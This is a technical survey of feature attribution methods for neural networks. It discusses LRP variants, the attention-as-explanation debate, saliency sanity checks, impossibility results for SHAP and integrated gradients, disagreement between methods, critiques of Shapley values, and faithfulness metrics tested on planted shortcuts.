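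One solution, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values. A word then gets no credit for directing attention to another word. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) instead splits each product's relevance equally between the attention weight and the value. The weight's half continues through the softmax to the queries and keys.

When all the comparisons are 0, the softmax still gives each of N tokens a weight of 1/N, so part of its output doesn't come from its input. AttnLRP assigns some of the relevance to that part. Normalisation layers, which rescale each vector, would lose almost all the relevance under a linear approximation at the actual input, so AttnLRP treats the scaling factor as fixed and passes the relevance through unchanged.

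AttnLRP also gives every neuron a relevance score. Achtibat and colleagues used these scores to find a neuron in a small language model that was active on texts about cold weather and helped the model complete "Ice bears live in the" with "Arctic". When they switched this neuron off and amplified another linked to sweets, the model wrote about a candy store instead. This is good evidence that the neurons affect the output, but it is a single example, and it is only weak evidence of how accurate the scores for the input words are.

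### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights look like an attribution because they assign one number to each token. Many people read them that way until Jain and Wallace (2019) objected in *Attention is not Explanation*. As Sarpong and Commey summarise the criticism, other sets of attention weights can lead to the same or nearly the same prediction, so the prediction does not identify the weights the model used. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that attention can be one plausible explanation without being the only one, and proposed testing whether an attention pattern is plausible for the model in question.

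In the toy review, a classifier with attention could put all its weight on "dull" or all of it on "boring" and reach 0.9 either way. The existence of the second weighting doesn't show that the classifier failed to use the first, but it does mean that someone who sees no attention on "boring" can't conclude that the word would have made no difference. Much of the dispute therefore seems to come from different meanings of "reasons". Jain and Wallace's point is damaging if an explanation should show which changes to the input matter, and less so if it should describe one step in the internal computation.

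Attention weights are incomplete even as a description of the computation. Sundararajan and colleagues warned in 2017 that in recurrent networks a word can also influence the output through the network's memory. Achtibat and colleagues point out that in transformers the weights are the same whichever class one wants to explain, and that other layers store much of the factual knowledge. Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of all the layers together to improve on single-layer weights, but it still leaves out the value vectors and everything outside attention.

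*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared rollout with methods that cover the whole network, using BERT, a fairly small transformer. It measured how well each method's scores correlated with erasure scores. It also used a removal test, which deletes words from most to least important, then from least to most important, and measures the gap between the two curves of the model's score. Achtibat and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama 2, a larger language model. The table shows the results for IMDB film reviews. Higher is better, and only numbers in the same column are comparable.

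| Method | Correlation with erasure, BERT | Removal test, BERT | Removal test, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | −0.72 | 1.23 |
| Attention rollout | 0.04 | 1.47 | −0.64 |
| CP-LRP | 0.26 | 6.75 | 1.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.25 | 6.36 | 2.50 |

On Llama 2, attention rollout did worse than a random ranking, which scored about 0. When Achtibat and colleagues weighted the attention by gradients, the score rose to 1.61. On a second task, predicting the next word in Wikipedia articles, this combination ranked second to AttnLRP. So attention contains useful information about what affects a prediction, but the raw weights are a poor reference for a model's reasons, though they remain tempting because they take little computation.

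The rest of the table also gives reason to distrust general rankings. Integrated gradients and rollout swap places between the two models, and so do CP-LRP and AttnLRP. On shorter film reviews, You and colleagues found a correlation with erasure of 0.52 for CP-LRP and only 0.22 for AttnLRP, yet AttnLRP did slightly better on the removal test. A low correlation with erasure isn't necessarily a fault, since erasure's own ranking scored only 3.14 on the removal test for the IMDB reviews. That is less than half the score of either version of LRP, perhaps because deleting single words misses redundancy between them.

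### Why access to the inside is not enough

All of these methods use information that erasure doesn't use, but that doesn't necessarily make them more faithful. Computing a gradient involves every layer, but the result describes only how the output responds to small changes near one input. The two programs for the toy classifier in the first section take different steps and have identical gradients. LRP does depend on the steps, but its designers chose how to split the relevance, and nothing in the network determines that each factor of a product should get half. Attention weights are real intermediate values, but the output also depends on many others.

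Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised a test of whether an attribution depends on what the model has learned. A saliency map is an attribution for an image, displayed as a picture. They replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, one layer at a time, starting at the output. After each stage they recomputed the map and compared it with the original. If a map hardly changes when the weights are randomized, it can't be describing what the network learned.

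Plain gradients changed substantially, but guided backpropagation hardly changed. This method discards negative gradients at each ReLU and tends to produce sharp, attractive pictures. Adebayo and colleagues noticed that its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines in an image without using any classifier.

The result for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on how the researchers compared the maps. After they scrambled several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. When they included the signs of the values, the correlation with the original map dropped to zero almost as soon as the scrambling began. Both methods multiply the gradients by the input (or its distance from the baseline), so the shape of the bird shows through even when the gradients are random. A viewer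 could easily mistake that shape for evidence that the network had recognised the bird.

A second test used networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which could only memorise the training images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence for the prediction.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, question how much these tests prove, arguing that the results were partly due to the choice of task. When an image shows a single digit on an empty background, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so the maps for a trained network and a random one may both correctly highlight it. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks where the correct maps for the two networks should differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation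 highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for a random one, so it passed the test on this task.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems. First, scrambling from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the network's output can't depend on it, so a faithful map should leave it blank both before and after scrambling. Second, some networks have connections that carry signals past the scrambled layer. In one such network, the scores for 1,000 classes before and after scrambling a layer were clearly correlated, so a faithful explanation should not have changed completely.

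They also object to how the test measures similarity. Two maps of random noise have almost nothing in common, so a method that returned noise would get an excellent score. This favours methods with noisy maps, including plain gradients. Binder and colleagues report that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP rank poorly on the test, yet clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients when researchers measure how much covering the highlighted regions changes the prediction. Sarpong and Commey's survey, by contrast, lists LRP as passing the scrambling test.

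None of these critics defends a method that ignores the model. Failing the test is a good reason to suspect a method if the scrambling changed what the network responds to. Passing is weak evidence of faithfulness, because random noise would also pass.

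## What can and cannot be inferred from an attribution score

An attribution may depend on everything the model has learned and be calculated without error, but still not answer the reader's question. Suppose a bank's attribution gives +0.3 to an applicant's years in her current job. She will probably conclude that one more year would improve her chances. The score doesn't support that conclusion, and for some models another year would reduce her chances.

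### A theorem about complete and linear methods

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients, can fail to do better than random guessing at this kind of inference. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the change in the score from the baseline, and linear if its attribution for the sum of two models is the sum of their attributions.

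The theorem treats the applicant as someone carrying out a hypothesis test. Her hypothesis is that one more year would raise the score, and she has some rule for accepting or rejecting it once she has seen the attribution. The rule's sensitivity is the probability that it accepts the hypothesis when the hypothesis is true. Its specificity is the probability that it rejects the hypothesis when it is false. Both are worst-case figures over all the models that the bank might be using. Someone who ignores the attribution and accepts the hypothesis 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. According to the theorem, no rule can beat this kind of guessing:

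specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

The proof assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough for the output to change far from the input while staying the same near it, which neural networks easily satisfy. It also assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the region the hypothesis is about.

One feature is enough to see how this works. Let the applicant have 3 years in her job, let the baseline be 0 years, and let her question concern only the range from 2 to 4 years. Here are three possible models, each made of straight segments between the points shown:

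| Model | Score at 0 years | At 2 years | At 3 years | At 4 years | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.3 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | +0.3 |

With a single feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the score at 3 years minus the score at 0. Models A and B are identical between 2 and 4 years but have opposite attributions. Models A and C have the same attribution, although another year helps under A and hurts under C.

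Any rule based on the attribution must treat A and C alike. If it accepts "another year would help" with probability p, it is right about A with probability p and right about C with probability 1 − p. Its sensitivity is therefore at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p, which gives the theorem.

The argument for many features uses linearity. We can add to any model a correction that depends on only one feature and is 0 near the applicant's value of that feature but not further away. This doesn't change the model's behaviour near the input. The new attribution is the old one plus the attribution of the correction, which SHAP and integrated gradients assign entirely to that feature. The feature's score therefore changes by minus the correction's average value at the baseline, which can be any number. By adding one such correction per feature, we can set every score to any value without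 changing the model's behaviour near the input, so two models with opposite local behaviour can have identical attributions.

The theorem limits what a reader can learn from SHAP and integrated gradients, which satisfy both completeness and linearity. Sarpong and Commey instead describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

### How much the theorem rules out

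The theorem is a worst-case result, and credit models aren't trained to be misleading. A network trained on ordinary data may well behave similarly near the input and near the baseline, as model A does, and the sign of an attribution would then usually be a good guide. The theorem shows only that a reader can't determine from the attribution itself whether the network behaves this way.

The room for error depends partly on the number of features. In a text of n words, the effect of deleting one word from the full text has a weight of only 1/n in that word's Shapley value. The remaining weight goes to the effects of deleting it from versions of the text that already lack other words. If the model score is a probability, a word in a 20-word review would need a Shapley value above 0.95 to guarantee that deleting it from the full review lowers the score. Values that high are rare, because all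 20 must add up to at most 1.

Bilodeau and colleagues also looked beyond the worst case. They retrained networks on tabular and image data and used attributions for two practical tasks, recourse (finding a change to the input that would improve the outcome) and detecting whether a model relied on a spurious feature. SHAP and integrated gradients often did little better than random guessing, while plain gradients and LIME did better on some of the tasks.

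It makes sense that gradients and LIME had an advantage on questions about small changes. Neither method is complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them, and both focus on the model's behaviour near the input. A gradient describes the effect of an extremely small change exactly. For the applicant, it would correctly be positive under models A and B and negative under C. It can mislead about larger changes, such as when the score is saturated.

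Erasure of single features is not complete either. In the toy film review, the two erasure scores add up to 0, although the classifier's score rises by 0.7 from the baseline to the full review. The theorem therefore doesn't count against erasure. An erasure score correctly measures how much the classifier's score falls when a word is deleted or swapped for one particular replacement. It doesn't measure the effect of other changes, such as changing "dull" to "brilliant".

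### Putting the question to the model

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model to find out. They found that repeated model evaluations can outperform many other, more complex attribution methods once the task is precisely defined.

The bank can easily test whether an extra year would help the applicant by adding one year to her record and running the model again. To estimate how often an extra year would help applicants like her, it can draw a random sample of them and make the same change to each record. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, 185 applicants are enough to estimate the share to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, regardless of how many features the model has.

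Testing takes more model calls when there are many possible changes, as in the search for the smallest set of words that flips a label. An attribution may help to decide which changes to try first. If it is wrong, testing its suggestions wastes a few model calls, but accepting it without a check leaves a false explanation of the prediction.

Anyone who tests the classifier directly also has to specify what counts as a realistic change. Someone who has spent another year in her job is also a year older, so the bank has to decide whether to change her age as well. Attribution methods involve the same choice in how they define an absent feature, but it is easier to overlook there.

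### How much the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to a prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with which sign, but not about differences between the raw numbers, which they knew to be on different scales.

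Krishna and colleagues then measured disagreement between six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the input. Their simplest measure, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two attributions have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared features that have the same rank in both attributions.

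On a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants and their risk of reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of attribution methods produced negatively correlated feature rankings for multiple defendants. Feature agreement looked better, but it could not fall below 0.6, because the comparison used the top five of only seven features and any two such lists share at least three.

The methods disagreed more on text. Krishna and colleagues compared the 11 words that each method ranked highest, about a quarter of an average sentence, for a classifier of news topics. Most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1, meaning they put the same word in the same position less than a tenth of the time.

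The pattern was quite different for images. LIME and KernelSHAP, which both scored patches of pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.90 and shared 95% of their top features. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. Feature size seems to affect agreement a lot, though the two comparisons also involved different methods.

On tabular data, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed. Some of this disagreement arises because only the second pair multiplies gradients by the feature's value or its distance from the baseline, so both rankings may be correct.

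Later studies have also found disagreement and have begun to separate its causes. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared SHAP's and LIME's overall feature rankings for a credit-risk model. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features, but the order of those eight was only moderately correlated (Kendall's τ of 0.43, where 1 means the same order). With eight features, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance. The clearest conflict was over home ownership, which LIME ranked first and SHAP ranked eleventh.

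Random sampling is another cause of disagreement. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) ran KernelSHAP and LIME repeatedly on unchanged inputs to measure how much their scores varied by chance. It then replaced exact ages with coarser values. KernelSHAP's score for age changed by more than its chance variation in all six conditions, but LIME's did in only two. Running LIME again on the same inputs changed its ranking of features more than coarsening the ages did. Krishna and colleagues had mostly avoided this problem by using large samples or adding samples until the explanations settled, so noise probably doesn't account for much of the disagreement they found.

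Attributions can also differ because the models differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared SHAP attributions for models whose predictions agreed, and traced the disagreement between the attributions to the family each model came from. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify heart recordings, found differences even within one family. When the researchers retrained a network on the same data from a different random start, the new attributions had an average correlation of only 0.52 with the old ones.

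That study cites implementation invariance, the property that models with the same output on every input receive the same attributions. But its networks were only similarly accurate on test data, which doesn't mean they had the same output on every input. Models A and B, whose attributions have opposite signs, would also look equally accurate if every applicant in the test data had between 2 and 4 years in her job. Each of the study's attributions could be correct for its own network, but it would still be a mistake to treat one of them as a discovery about hearts.

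Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two conflicting methods is correct usually makes no sense, because the methods rest on different assumptions. This seems right when the methods measure different things, but two estimates of the same quantity can be compared for accuracy. Agreement between methods is weak evidence, since gradient times input and integrated gradients can produce the same ranking even when neither measures what the reader wants to know. LIME and integrated gradients also disagree about language models' explanations of their own answers.

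People tend to choose between conflicting attributions by habit. Krishna and colleagues showed researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting attributions and asked which one they would rely on. Participants favoured KernelSHAP, and in 86% of responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a method they liked, or didn't know what to do.

### The logic-based objection to Shapley values

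Another criticism starts from a strict definition of which features matter. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their present values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed, and irrelevant otherwise. In the toy film review, "dull" and "boring" are each sufficient on their own, so both are relevant.

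*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* showed that exact Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. This is separate from the usual complaint that SHAP only approximates them. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a very small example with two features:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
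| 1 | 1 | 1 (the case to explain) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The output is 1 whenever feature 1 is 1, so feature 1 is relevant and feature 2 is irrelevant. If all four rows are equally likely, the average output is 0.75 when neither value is known, 1 when only feature 1 is known, 1.25 when only feature 2 is known, and 1 when both are known. Feature 1 adds 0.25 if it becomes known first and subtracts 0.25 if it becomes known second, so its Shapley value is 0 even though it is relevant. Feature 2 adds 0.5 if it becomes known first and nothing if it becomes known second, so its Shapley value is 0.25 even though it is irrelevant.

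The two features are independent here, so switching between marginal and conditional draws wouldn't change the result. Létoffé and colleagues give an example of the same problem in which both the features and the output vary continuously instead of being limited to 0s and 1s. Marques-Silva (2023) argues in *Explainability is NOT a Game* that results like this challenge the use of such scores in high-stakes fields.

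The scores mislead here for two reasons. Shapley values average over every set of known features, so feature 2 gets credit for situations in which feature 1 is unknown, even though feature 1 is known in the case being explained. Shapley values also depend on the size of the outputs in other cases. If the output in the third row were 0.5 instead of 1.5, feature 1 would get 0.375 and feature 2 only 0.125, although feature 1 would still determine the prediction.

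In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) looked for the same problem in published decision trees. They found an irrelevant feature with a larger absolute score than a relevant one in 151 of 768 cases for a tree for medical diagnosis, and in 82 of 486 for a tree that predicts whether a fruit is ripe. The cases are all possible combinations of feature values, each counted once, so the rate among real patients could be higher or lower.

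They also answer several objections. One is that the examples are contrived. They reply that a single counterexample is enough to refute a theory, and that the published trees have the problem too. Another objection is that a different definition of Shapley values, such as one with a fixed baseline, might avoid the problem. They report that their first experiments with baselines gave even worse results.

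A more serious objection is that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. Huang and Marques-Silva reply that they can't imagine any interpretation of the scores that wouldn't mislead people when the decisive feature gets 0. They also point out that earlier advocates of Shapley values had promised that features with no influence would get a score of 0.

One of their own cases suggests such a meaning. For one patient, the medical tree's prediction follows from age together with either vomiting or the zone where the patient lives. Petechiae, small spots on the skin, are irrelevant, yet their absence gets −0.143, while vomiting and zone get 0.045 each. The tree gives the same prediction to any patient who has petechiae, so their absence makes that prediction less likely across all possible patients, even though it makes no difference to this one. The negative score reasonably describes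 the effect across all possible patients, but a doctor who wants to know what decided this patient's result would probably misread it.

The critics are therefore right that a score of 0 doesn't mean a feature played no part, and that a higher rank doesn't mean a feature did more to determine the prediction. Their stronger claim, that the scores have no sensible meaning, is less convincing. Erasure also sometimes fails their test. It passes in the two-feature example, where changing feature 1 affects the prediction and changing feature 2 doesn't, but it gives 0 to both relevant words in the toy film review.

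The critics have since proposed a repair that keeps Shapley's formula but redefines the underlying game. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva looked for a better definition in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) also argues for a new one. In the version Létoffé and colleagues describe, v(S) is 1 if the set S is sufficient for the prediction and 0 if it isn't. Feature 1 in the example then gets 1 and feature 2 gets 0, while "dull" and "boring" get 0.5 each.

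Checking whether a set of features is sufficient is hard for a complex model, so the tool nuSHAP can check it against a sample of inputs instead. This weakens the guarantee. If no other input in the sample shares the set's fixed feature values, the sample can't contain a counterexample, and the set passes automatically.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the top features under nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets, using a measure that runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical rankings. The average was 0 for images of handwritten digits and 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies irises. Their conclusion that there is essentially no correlation fits the first result but not the second.

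"Irrelevant" can also refer to the world instead of the model. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and other methods for giving non-zero scores to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with what the model predicts. Suppose one sensor records a signal mixed with background noise, and a second records only the noise. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first. The second sensor reveals nothing about the signal by itself, but the model uses it, so a score of 0 would misdescribe the model. However, its non-zero score is not evidence that the second sensor detects the signal.

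## Testing an attribution by changing the input or planting the answer

When two attributions of the same prediction disagree, researchers usually run an experiment to try to decide between them. They either change the parts of the input that each attribution ranks highest and see how the model's score changes, or train a model to rely on a planted cue and check whether the attribution finds it. Neither experiment has a standard version. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a review that found more than 400 metrics for evaluating explanations. They also cite several studies that found many of the popular metrics unreliable.

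### Five criteria and how they conflict

Let f(x) be the model score for the original input and R the set of features that an explanation picks out. For an attribution, R is usually the k features with the highest scores. DeYoung and colleagues introduced two criteria for text in 2020:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

Comprehensiveness measures how much the classifier's score for the predicted class drops when the words picked out by the attribution are deleted. It should be high if the prediction depends on those words. Sufficiency measures how much the score drops when only those words are kept, so it should be low. The flip rate is stricter than comprehensiveness because it counts only edits that change the predicted class.

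In the toy film review, where either word alone is enough, an explanation that names only "dull" scores 0 on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. That is the best possible score for sufficiency but a failing one for comprehensiveness.

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses the attribution's numbers instead of a selected set. It treats the attribution φ as a forecast of how far the score will fall when the input changes by I:

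infidelity = average of [ Σ φᵢIᵢ − (f(x) − f(x − I)) ]²

Infidelity is averaged over changes the researcher chooses, and lower is better. The choice of changes can decide which method scores best. If the changes are deletions of single words from the toy review, the erasure scores of 0 and 0 have an infidelity of 0, while the Shapley values, 0.35 for each word, have an infidelity of 0.1225. If the only change is to delete both words, the Shapley values have an infidelity of 0 and the erasure scores have an infidelity of 0.49.

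The remaining two criteria use the whole ranking. For a deletion curve, researchers remove features one after another, starting with the highest-ranked, and record the score at each step. For an insertion curve, they start from a blank or blurred input and restore the features in the same order:

deletion = average over k of f(x without the top k features)

insertion = average over k of f(the top k features alone)

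A good ranking has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) describes deletion and insertion curves as the standard benchmarks for attributions. However, a high insertion score can also arise through internal routes that the classifier did not use for the original prediction.

Shanklin and colleagues use a four-feature example to prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each reverse the rankings of the other two. The model's score, scaled to a probability, is 1 when all four features are present. Removing feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers the score by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 or 0.05, respectively. When only two features are present, the score is 0.05 for features 1 and 2, 0.35 for 2 and 3, 0.30 for 3 and 4, and 0.25 for 1 and 4. The score is 0 when one feature or none is present.

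The table compares three attributions of this prediction. The insertion and deletion scores are averages of the same numbers over the five steps from no features to all four.

| Attribution for features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low) | Comprehensiveness (high) | Insertion (high) | Deletion (low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 1, 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
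| B: 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 2, 3 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| C: 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 3, 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.39 |

Attribution A is the best by infidelity and deletion, B by sufficiency and insertion, and C by comprehensiveness. The model is ordinary in that adding a feature never lowers its score. The metrics disagree because the features interact. Feature 1 matters most when the other three are present, but features 1 and 2 barely raise the score without the others.

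### What an explanation claims depends on its use

Shanklin and colleagues think further research is unlikely to show which criterion is right, because the criteria don't estimate the same quantity. Judging accuracy requires a definite claim, and an attribution doesn't come with one. Someone can read it as a forecast of what happens when each feature changes, as a ranking, or as a way to select a few features. A selected set of words can in turn mean that the prediction depends on those words or that they are enough to support it. Faithfulness is therefore not fully defined until someone decides what the explanation is for.

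Their example is credit, where a lender in the United States that turns down an applicant must give her the "principal reasons". Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with Shapley values. The procedure takes the difference between the applicant's log-odds of default (a rescaled probability) and those of an approved reference applicant, divides it among factors such as credit history, and names the factors with the largest shares.

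Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever the other factors are. The Shapley values for the two interacting factors are 2 each, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If that figure was a clerical error, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

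Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this case but fail in another. If either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so both get 0, like "dull" and "boring". For this reason, Shanklin and colleagues leave open how to treat interactions. They do find reasons to prefer some reference applicants over others. The official interpretation of the rules lists comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score as one acceptable method. A reference near that threshold also shows the applicant where she fell short, which is part of the notice's purpose. The Wells Fargo researchers used a considerably stronger applicant as the reference in their illustration.

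This is a good argument for choosing a behavioural test according to its use. But every criterion in the analysis compares the model's scores on different inputs, so none of them can show whether an explanation matches the internal computation.

### When the altered input is strange

All five criteria require running the model on altered inputs, so they share the off-distribution problem with attribution methods that remove features. Removing a third of a review's words may lower the score because those words were evidence or only because the remaining text is odd, and the drop looks the same either way.

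Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, measured how unfamiliar colours in the input affect a classifier. They built an image classifier by setting its weights by hand, so they knew which pixels it used. The network counts the pixels of certain colours and predicts the most common of those colours. They made a second version with extra channels that respond to any unfamiliar colour and feed into the count through random connections. The two versions behave the same on ordinary images, but the second becomes unpredictable when someone changes a pixel to a colour it was not designed for.

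They ranked attribution methods by how well each one found the pixels that the network used, and then ranked them again by the standard criteria. For insertion, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.42 in the well-behaved network and 0.02 in the unpredictable one, which made it a mediocre guide in the first and useless in the second. The correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47 for deletion, and from 0.81 to 0.65 for Sensitivity-N, which compares the summed attributions of random groups of features with the effect of removing them. Insertion may suffer most because it starts from an image in which everything has been replaced.

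A method and its test can also share the same flaw. If LIME replaces words with a mask token that disrupts the model's predictions, its scores will partly measure that disruption. A deletion test that uses the same mask token will then seem to confirm the scores.

### Retraining and masked training

Hooker and colleagues (2019) proposed a remedy called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". For every example in the dataset, researchers remove the features that an attribution method ranks highest. They then train a new model on what is left and measure how much accuracy falls. Because the new model is trained on inputs with these gaps, the fall can't be due to the gaps being unfamiliar. If accuracy falls a lot, the removed features contained information that the rest of the input couldn't replace.

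ROAR requires a lot of computation, since each attribution method needs a new model for each amount removed. A more serious problem is that the test no longer examines the model that made the prediction. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that uses only feature 1 in a dataset where feature 2 is equally informative. A correct attribution identifies feature 1, but when that feature is removed, the retrained model uses feature 2 and is just as accurate, so the correct attribution fails the test. ROAR is therefore better suited to finding which features carry unique information about the label than which ones a particular model used.

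The alternative is to train the original model on inputs with missing parts, so that it is already used to them when the test begins. Hase, Xie and Bansal did this in 2021, and Andreas Madsen and colleagues did so in 2024. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Training replaces a random share of the tokens, from none to all, with a mask token, and the model learns to restore the originals. It therefore learns to represent "no information at this position", which makes masking familiar "by construction".

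This only helps people who can train the model themselves. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Its design also routes predictions through a layer of human-readable concepts, so the comparison doesn't isolate any performance loss from masking.

Masked training also changes what the model does. In Janzing and colleagues' table with two identical columns, the original model uses column A and ignores B. A model trained with values masked at random would learn to use B whenever A was missing. Masking A would then hardly affect the score, and an attribution that gave B some of the credit would be correct for this model but wrong for the original. Masked training therefore makes the explanation easier to test, but only for a model trained this way.

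Miró-Nicolau and colleagues avoid the problem of strange inputs by using artificial data in which an object with a missing part is still a valid input. They build on a set of synthetic bird images, where a bird without wings is as valid as any other, and extend the idea to black-and-white images, tables and time series. They report significant limitations in all three settings for the nine methods they tested. However, they define the correct answer for each part as its erasure score, the fall in the classifier's score when that part alone is removed, so their tests still favour one definition of importance. For the toy film review, the correct answer would be 0 for both words, and Shapley values would be marked wrong for dividing the credit.

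### Planted words

Someone who plants the cause of a prediction knows part of the answer in advance, but it is hard to make sure that the model uses the planted cue. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on images in which objects in the centre and at the edge both indicated the label. It reached 100% accuracy without using the objects in the centre, so a test that expected attributions to include them would have given a correct attribution a lower score.

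Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, addressed this with two checks. They took three text datasets, two of film reviews and one of toxic comments, and enlarged each by 20% with examples containing a shortcut made of invented tokens. In the simplest version, one token determines the label. In the second, the token determines the label only if another special token is present. In the third, the label depends on the order of two tokens. They also inserted single tokens from the two-token shortcuts into ordinary examples, so that one token alone wouldn't predict the label.

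The checks used test texts whose labels depended only on the shortcut. Models trained on the enlarged data classified at least 99.7% of these texts correctly, while models trained on the original data classified 50% correctly, which is chance. The shortcut was therefore necessary and sufficient for high accuracy on those texts.

The hit rate is the share of shortcut tokens among the top k in the attribution, where k is the length of the shortcut. These are the results for the shorter film reviews, which average 20 tokens:

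| Method | BERT: one token | BERT: token in context | BERT: order | LSTM: one token | LSTM: token in context | LSTM: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (length of the vector) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| LIME, 3,000 masks | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

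The plain gradient, the simplest of these methods, was almost perfect on BERT, but on the LSTM it usually found only one token of each pair. Gradient times input was good on the LSTM and poor on BERT, where it missed a single decisive token 71% of the time. LIME was the only method that did reasonably well throughout this table, though its hit rate fell to 0.59 for BERT on one of the shortcuts in the toxic comments.

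Small settings mattered as much as the choice of method. The gradient for each token is a vector, which has to be reduced to one score. Using the vector's length gave BERT's hit rate of 0.99 for the single token, while averaging its values gave about 0.4, presumably because positive and negative values cancel. The hit rate for integrated gradients rose from 0.29 to 0.71 on the same test when the baseline was a mask token instead of zeros. Bastings and colleagues trained each model only once, so small differences in the table may be noise, but these gaps are too large to dismiss.

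### Planted marks in images

Zhou and colleagues forced the model to use the planted cue by making sure nothing else predicted the label. They took photographs of two similar bird species, assigned the labels at random, and altered the images in one class, for example with a watermark, a blur or a change of brightness. Because the labels were random, a network could beat 50% accuracy only by detecting the alteration. Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy.

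For these networks, nearly all of the attribution should fall within the altered region. No method achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69% of its attribution inside regions that covered 40% of the image. Methods often found a watermark but missed its absence, which was the only evidence for the other class. SHAP also found large watermarks more easily than small ones, but people need the most help with cues they can't easily see.

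Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, found the same asymmetry inside a small language model. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's internal values into many separate features, scored those features, and compared pairs of sentences that differed in a known way. The attributions located sentiment signals with an AUROC of 0.792 when the change inserted them and 0.520 when it deleted them, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

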